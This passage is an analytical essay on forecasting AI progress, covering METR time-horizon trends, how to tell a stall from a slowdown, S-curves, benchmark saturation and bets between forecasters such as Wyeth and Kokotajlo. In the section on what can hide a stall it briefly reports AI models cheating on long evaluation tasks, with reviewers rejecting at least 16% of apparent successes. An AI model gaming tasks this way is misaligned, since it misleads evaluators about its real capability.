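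The percentages partly depend on how the team chose its comparisons. For the molecules and one of the networks, the known better solution was the best from 100 earlier runs. Most single runs will fall short of that even when nothing has gone wrong, though the team allowed some margin for this. The team didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, and its runs on GPU code stopped after 200 attempts.

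Even so, this is the most direct evidence that automated research can repeat the field's alleged mistake. For now it probably does the companies little harm, because people still choose the directions and can restart a search elsewhere. Agents may make it easier to leave the valley, since they reduce the cost of trying an unfashionable design at small scale. The danger grows as people stop choosing the directions, as they would under full automation.

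### Why Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Forecasts of full automation vary a lot, though many have moved earlier. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gave a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human feedback, expects AI to start automating AI research as it has mathematics, with much faster gains within a year or two. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simple model to project 99% automation in about 2032. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration was.

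In a debate, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put them at more than 50%. They differ mainly because they disagree about whether better software alone could set one off. In the scenario they both imagine, the stock of chips is fixed and the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed, but AI systems use these more and more efficiently to improve themselves, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months.

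Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to show that the loop would continue through many tenfold improvements. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Once that happens, he thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot, and he expects present weaknesses, such as how much data models need, to disappear fairly quickly.

In the feedback equation, the software improvement needed to reach a given research speed depends heavily on β. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal speed. With β = 0.35, the speed grows as A^0.2, so software would have to become 20⁵ = 3.2 million times as efficient before research went that fast. With β = 0.05, the speed grows as the square root of A, and a 400-fold improvement would be enough. These figures leave out any jump in speed when AI takes over from people. Both values are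 in the accelerating range, but β = 0.35 would justify Erdil's doubts, while β = 0.05 would make Kokotajlo's forecast look reasonable. METR's estimate isn't enough to tell which value is right, because it covers a single year in which people were still doing much of the research.

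## How to tell a stall from a slowdown

In METR's latest figures, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the next few models fall short of that pace, some people will say that language models have hit a wall, and others will blame the tests. Measurements can settle part of this argument, but that takes longer than most people making such claims allow.

### Capability over time and per unit of input

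Time horizons are a convenient scale because each doubling can count as one step. Let y = log₂ h, where h is the 50% time horizon. Then y rises by 1 whether the horizon goes from two hours to four or from 20 to 40, and the pace of progress is

b = (change in y) / (months passed)

A horizon that doubles every four months has b = 0.25. If it doubles every eight months, b is 0.125.

A forecast for a single date also implies a growth rate. The Manifold forecasting question *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) started from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching 6 hours a year later would require doubling every nine months, and reaching 8 hours would require doubling every seven. At one point traders gave only about a one-in-five chance to 16 hours or more, which requires doubling about every four and a half months. In May 2026, well before the deadline,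 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The same change of pace can have different causes, so it helps to measure progress against the inputs as well. If X is the computing power used in training, the return on it is

r = (change in y) / (change in log₂ X)

and b equals r times the monthly growth of log₂ X. Suppose horizons double three times a year while training compute grows fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings. Each doubling of compute then comes with 1.3 doublings of the horizon. If compute growth dropped to 50% a year and r stayed the same, horizons would double only every 16 months. Progress would run at a quarter of its old pace even though scaling worked as well as ever. (This calculation also credits compute with the effect of better methods, so it is only a rough guide.)

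In a stall, b and r are both close to zero while X keeps growing. In a slowdown, b is lower than before but still clearly above zero, regardless of r. If b falls to zero because X stopped growing, we can't tell from the data whether further scaling would have worked.

In late 2024 Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of ideal agents, wrote that language models seemed to have plateaued about a year earlier. Another forum user replied that the computing power used to train the largest base models had grown only three- to fivefold in the two years since OpenAI trained GPT-4. On that estimate, developers had hardly tried further scaling when Wyeth thought it had failed.

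When a benchmark is saturated, its scores level off even if models keep improving. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that improves from a capability of 0 to 1 raises its score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a sharpness of 1. On the same benchmark, improving from 4 to 5 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. To find out whether a flat score means a stall or saturation, testers can give the old and new models a harder benchmark. If the new models clearly do better, the old benchmark was saturated.

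### Exponential growth and S-curves

Many sceptics accept that progress has been exponential but expect it to follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. This is reasonable, since nothing grows exponentially forever, but the two curves look almost the same until growth starts to slow.

Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months and stand at 40 hours, roughly the working week that recent models have reached. Compare plain exponential growth with an S-curve whose ceiling K is 160 hours, or about a working month:

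h = 160 / (1 + 3 × 2^(−t/4))

Here t is the number of months from now.

| Time | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 5 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 8 months ago | 10 hours | 12.3 hours |
| 4 months ago | 20 hours | 22.9 hours |
| Now | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| In 4 months | 80 hours | 64 hours |
| In 8 months | 160 hours | 91 hours |
| In 12 months | 320 hours | 116 hours |

The curves' past readings differ by at most 28%, far less than the error bars on any recent model, but a year from now the curves differ almost threefold. So a straight line on METR's logarithmic graph is no evidence against a ceiling only four times above the latest model.

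The slope of the S-curve falls before the horizon gets near the ceiling. It equals the early slope multiplied by (1 − h/K), so at 40 hours it has dropped by a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.19 doublings per month. At 80 hours it is half the early slope, or one doubling every eight months. Someone measuring carefully might hope to detect the bend at that point.

But the same graph is not evidence for a ceiling either. The past readings would fit a ceiling of 160,000 hours just as well, so a sceptic needs a separate reason to expect a particular one. Wyeth expected progress to stall when horizons reached somewhere between 4 and 16 hours, because he thought that problems of that length require a person to build a sophisticated model of the problem, and that LLMs could not do this. This specific prediction made his view much easier to test than a general belief in S-curves.

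### How many models does it take?

Individual models scatter around any trend. Some are better at METR's kind of task than at other work, and the measurements are noisy. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two thirds of models land within a factor of 1.4 of the trend line. If we fit a straight line to y, the standard error of its slope is

s = 0.5 / √(Σ (t − t̄)²)

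where t is each model's release date in months and t̄ the average date.

Six models spread evenly over 12 months come out at 0, 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12 months. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 100.8, so s is about 0.05. Now consider three possibilities for the true trend:

| Horizons double | True slope per month | Distance from the next case, over 12 months | The same, over 6 months |
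|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 months | 0.25 | 2.5 standard errors | 1.25 standard errors |
| Every 8 months | 0.125 | 2.5 standard errors | 1.25 standard errors |
| Not at all | 0 | – | – |

A year of data is just about enough to tell a stall from a slowdown, or a slowdown from no change. If the same six models came out over six months, the standard error would double and these cases would be easy to confuse. Two years of data, at six models a year, would cut the standard error to 0.02, which would settle the question.

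Even the 12-month figure is slightly optimistic. Anyone testing for a slowdown has to estimate the scatter from the same six models, which raises the usual threshold for statistical significance from about 2 standard errors to about 2.8. The old trend is also uncertain. If its slope has a standard error of 0.05 too, the difference between the old and new slopes has a standard error of about 0.07, and a drop from 0.25 to 0.125 is only 1.8 standard errors.

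The first sign of the speed-up in METR's time horizons was an example of this problem. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's original report said the horizons might have doubled every three to five months in 2024, compared with every seven months over the long run. The suggestion turned out to be right, but a sensible reader in early 2025 could not have known that from the six data points behind it.

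One weak release is no reason to announce a stall. With a doubling every four months and a release every 2.4 months, each model should beat the one before it by 0.6 doublings on average, but the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. About one release in five will therefore score no higher than its predecessor even if the trend is intact. If six models lie exactly on the trend line and a seventh only equals the sixth, the estimated doubling time rises from 4.0 months to 4.5, which justifies lengthening a forecast slightly.

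A single release can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February 2026. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, more than double the previous record of 6.6, and GPT-5.3-Codex's at 6.5 hours, slightly less than the model it followed (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*). METR later corrected the Opus 4.6 estimate to about 12 hours, which was still the biggest jump so far. People who used only OpenAI's models might have concluded that progress had stopped.

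Wyeth had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In autumn 2025, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 113 minutes, below GPT-5's 137. He wrote that he had predicted the growth would turn into an S-curve, but added that this was only one data point and he might soon be wrong. Someone pointed out that he was comparing models from different companies. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was two thirds longer than the 68 minutes of Anthropic's Sonnet 4, released about four months before. Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November.

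Forecasters can avoid some of this by fixing a rule beforehand. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* asked whether there would be a stretch of at least four months in 2025 with a doubling time of more than six months. One participant scored it by checking whether each new model had at least twice the horizon of a record-holder less than six months older. OpenAI's o3 passed in April, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. The next model had until 7 December to beat 220 minutes, twice the horizon of Grok 4, and Opus 4.5 did so with two weeks to spare. The rule depends too much on single noisy records, but nobody could change it after seeing the results.

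### What can mimic or hide a stall

Benchmark saturation is the most common false sign of a stall, because scores can't rise much once models solve most of the tasks. According to Cotra, by early 2026 models had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Scores can still rise on MirrorCode, a newer test from Epoch AI and METR, because no model could do its hardest tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 of computing to finish a MirrorCode programming task that would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks.

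Testers can also underestimate a coding model by giving it poor agent software, which is the software that lets it run programs, keep notes and check its work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models that completed programming jobs worth months or years of human work with only moderately sophisticated agent software. The tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. The author guessed that the horizon for such tasks was at least a month in March 2026, when METR's best figure was about 12 hours. If he is right, the graph understated what models could do, and better agent software could produce a jump in the graph without a better model.

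Some gaps in the data are only gaps in testing. METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all. The last observation in Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, a chart of the highest horizon reached so far, dates from April 2026, and a reader could mistake the end of the line for the end of progress. Charts of records also can't fall. They stay flat between records and then jump, so even steady progress looks like a series of small stalls.

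Companies also decide when to release models, so if a developer holds back its best model for six months to work on safety, outsiders see six flat months and then a large jump. The delay used to be short. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grading of its own forecasts estimated that in early 2026 customers got the best coding agents only about a month after the developers did. METR's access to unreleased models at Anthropic reduces this problem, because researchers can plot models by the date training finished.

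A developer may also aim for cheaper models. If this year's model matches last year's at a tenth of the price, a graph of top scores shows a stall, while a graph of the best score available for $1 shows rapid progress. Here, "stall" refers to the best score at any price, but falling prices strongly affect how much work AI ends up doing.

Training to the test can hide a stall. *How to game the METR plot* points out that nearly all of the frontier progress in 2025 was on tasks lasting one to four hours, and METR had just 14 tasks in that range. With so few tasks, a developer who trained on similar ones could have moved the graph noticeably. Cheating by the model can also hide a stall. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The best defence is to test models on new private tasks. If models do much better on old tasks than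 on equally hard new ones, some of the measured progress was not real.

### Revenue and the markets

Revenue gives some indication of how useful models are, which benchmarks measure badly, but it can fall while capability rises. Suppose customers buy a million tasks a month at $10 each. A year later, a better model does the same tasks for $2 each, and customers buy four million a month. Monthly revenue has dropped from $10 million to $8 million, although AI does four times as much work. Competition can lower prices enough to cause such a drop even when technical progress hasn't slowed.

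Revenue could also keep growing long after models stopped improving, because most companies take years to reorganize their work around a new technology. Whether revenue growth is steady or slowing is therefore weak evidence about a stall. The most informative revenue figure would be how much customers pay for work that older models could not do, but no developer publishes it.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* shows how hard it is to agree on financial criteria. Remmelt, who bet on a crash by the end of 2026, wins $25,000 if it happens and pays $5,000 if it doesn't, so he breaks even if the chance is one in six. His opponent is called Marcus (not Gary Marcus). A crash requires two of three things:

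- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Nothing in the spending figures for 2026 suggests a collapse on this scale. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter alone was about 25 times the annual revenue that would count as a crash. Spending isn't revenue, though, and a company can spend investors' money for a while. But even if Remmelt won, the result would show that investors and customers had given up on AI companies, which could happen while models were still improving.

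Share prices and interest rates are even less direct evidence. Some economists expect interest rates to be very high if general AI is near, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Wyeth cited the lack of very high rates in 2025 as a reason to doubt that general AI was near. Others replied that the institutions that move markets were hardly thinking about general AI, so prices would have looked the same however close it was. Wyeth agreed that neither interest rates nor the stock market was a reliable guide.

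### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what one would expect to see over at least a year of continued growth in training compute, except in the row on returns.

| Indicator | Slowdown | Stall | Saturated test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on a fixed set of tasks | Doubles every 8 months, say, where it used to double every 4 | Stays flat at any task length | Levels off near the longest tasks |
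| Old and new models on new, harder tasks | New models win by less than before | New models barely win | New models win clearly |
| Pretraining loss on a fixed text | Falls more slowly | Stops falling in larger runs, unless the problem lies in later training | Falls as before |
| Gain per doubling of training compute | Unchanged if compute grew more slowly, lower if returns fell | Near zero | Unchanged on harder tests |
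| Best unreleased model | Small lead over released models | No lead, despite more compute | Clear lead, but only on hard tasks |
| Price of a fixed level of ability | Can keep falling | Can keep falling | Can keep falling |
| Revenue | No firm prediction | Eventually slows, perhaps years later | No firm prediction |

The comparison on harder tasks is the most useful because it needs no long history. Testers can run last year's models and this year's on the same day with the same software. The evidence in the bottom two rows gets a lot of press coverage but can't distinguish between the explanations.

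None of these readings would reveal a permanent gap, as Byrnes's example of the chess engine shows.

### Past predictions of a stall

A fair test scores pessimists and optimists by the same rule. It checks each prediction against the measure and date the forecaster named. If the forecaster gave no date, the test allows a year. If the forecaster gave no measure, it uses the general ones and gives credit for any narrower claim that held up.

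By this rule, Gary Marcus was wrong to claim in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and models' time horizons have since doubled every few months. His deeper complaint, about comprehension, can't be scored because he didn't specify a test that a model could pass or fail.

The November 2024 reports were right about pretraining at the time but wrong about overall progress. The full version of o1, released a month later, scored 12.7 points higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had six months earlier.

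The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's claim that AI had plateaued at the level of GPT-4 also had some evidence to support it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 3.8 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier. That is a gain of about 3 points a year, compared with 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. It would have been defensible to call that period a slowdown, although the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. But the claim proved wrong as a forecast within months.

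*A Bear Case*, which Ruthenis published in March 2025, is harder to assess because he expected continued progress and denied only that it would lead to general AI. He predicted that reinforcement learning would produce tools that worked reliably on particular kinds of task but would "reliably fail" on others. This looks partly right, since models have improved more slowly at judgement and messy work than at mathematics and code. But "reliably fail" was too strong, given the progress METR found in designing evaluations. He also predicted that the breakthrough needed for general AI would probably come in the 2030s, and it is too early to judge that prediction.

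GPT-5's release in August 2025 disappointed many people, who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was a modest step compared only with o3, released less than four months before. METR's published time horizons for o3 include 92 and 110 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about six months if o3's was 92 minutes and about a year if it was 110. GPT-5's progress therefore looks ordinary or alarming depending on which o3 estimate is used. By the end of November, Opus 4.5 had more than doubled GPT-5's horizon.

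Opinion inside the industry also swung. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes a senior employee of an AI company whose forecast had moved to a later date during 2025. He had thought training on mathematics and code might make models good at everything else, but he ruled this out because models that reasoned much better still couldn't book a flight. By January 2026, many people thought Opus 4.5 and Claude Code were changing this.

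### Two bets on slower progress

In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025), Wyeth argued that METR's graph of task lengths had too few points to support forecasts of superintelligence before 2030. He also thought the graph combined two kinds of progress. Models without special training in reasoning had levelled off at tasks of a few minutes in 2023, and the rest of the line came from reasoning models, which search for answers. In the comments, he wrote that progress had been slowing for two years and would stall if that continued. A bet on this would be easier to score than an article, because both sides would have to agree in advance on what would count as a stall.

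Daniel Kokotajlo pressed Wyeth for a prediction on which they would disagree and which could be tested before 2027. He asked whether METR's best time horizon, then about an hour, would at least quadruple in a year or plateau. Wyeth expected a plateau, but was more confident that the horizon would not grow 16-fold within two years. They later bet money on the question, and the discussion of the bet set the threshold at a horizon of eight hours by 2027.

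Wyeth conceded in February 2026, after the result for Opus 4.6. He wrote that he had expected for a couple of months to lose, but was still surprised by the score. He now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not, though he says METR's graph was only part of the reason he changed his mind. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly. The post now has a note saying it looks as if he was wrong.

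The measurement that ended the bet was poor, since its 95% interval began at 5.3 hours, but later models made the result much clearer. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours about 13 months after the original exchange, so even the 16-fold increase came well within Wyeth's two years.

The outcome of the bet is better evidence about a stall than about general AI. Another sceptic in the same discussion expected horizons to pass eight hours by 2027, perhaps as early as the end of 2025, but still put the chance that LLMs were not on the way to general AI at about 80%. He didn't dispute the trend on METR's tasks, but he doubted that it would carry over to real work.

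An older bet had a similar result. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that at most one of a list of events would happen before 2026. One event was a model scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* eventually gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. By then models had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not two conditions about real-world performance.

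### Forecasts that were too optimistic

The optimists' errors have mostly been about dates and practical work. Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the middle of 2025. The best score was still around 81% that December. Around then, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted, but not dramatically slower. His median date for general AI had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time he published the scenario.

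Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Dario Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6% but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Models can now prove unsolved theorems, which is one part of the definition, but they have not met the rest. Anthropic itself reported that Claude did none of the company's research in August entirely without people. With a few months left, the forecast will fail unless something changes very quickly.

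*Hurtling through 2026* checks a list of things its author had expected AI to be unable to do that year. Organizing a wedding for 100 guests, from finding the venue to keeping the seating chart, was still safely out of reach. People would pay for a system that could do it, so the author would expect to have heard of one. It was unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party. Perhaps agents already could, but only for someone willing to spend more on the software and computing than the party is worth, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that they can't.

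Forecasters who extrapolated the trend in time horizons have mostly been too cautious. METR's original paper predicted that models would reach tasks that take a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two more doublings, which would happen by the middle of 2027 at a doubling every 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even at the old seven-month pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The slowdown did not come in 2026, so the forecast will be right only if it comes in 2027.

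Even a good forecaster can soon be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected general AI soon. According to Planned Obsolescence, they registered their answers in advance to questions about benchmarks, dangerous capabilities, revenue and public attention. Ajeya Cotra came third, but her next forecast, of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, soon looked much too low. Cotra explains that she started from 20 hours and added only four because she could not tell whether the recent speed-up was real.

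### What a record of failures can prove

A simple calculation shows that the record is only weak evidence that predictions of a stall are always wrong.

Suppose that in March 2022 you thought there was a 50% chance that progress would stall within ten years, with every date in that period equally likely. By December 2026, 4.75 years have passed without a stall. The chance of that was about 52% if progress was going to stall within the ten years, and 100% if it wasn't. Your probability of a stall within the original ten years should therefore fall from 50% to 34%.

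The probability of a stall in the next 12 months, however, goes up. It started at 5% because a 50% chance was spread over ten years. Now a 34% chance is spread over the remaining 5.25 years, so the probability for the next year is about 6.6%. Someone who predicts a stall every year can therefore be wrong each time without the next year's prediction being any less likely to come true.

Several of the failed predictions were also based on the same evidence, so they count for less than the same number of independent failures would. Hoel and the November 2024 reports were both reacting to the same period of disappointing pretraining results, so they are closer to one failed prediction than two.

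The record is much stronger evidence against particular reasons for expecting a stall. Wyeth gave a reason why LLMs should get stuck in a certain range of task lengths, and models passed that range without getting stuck. This weakens his reason far more than the passage of five years weakens the general idea of a ceiling. A sceptic who now predicts a stall at, for example, tasks that take a working month needs to explain why that length should be different. Optimists who postpone a missed date by a year without changing the argument behind it likewise need to explain why the argument should hold for the new date.
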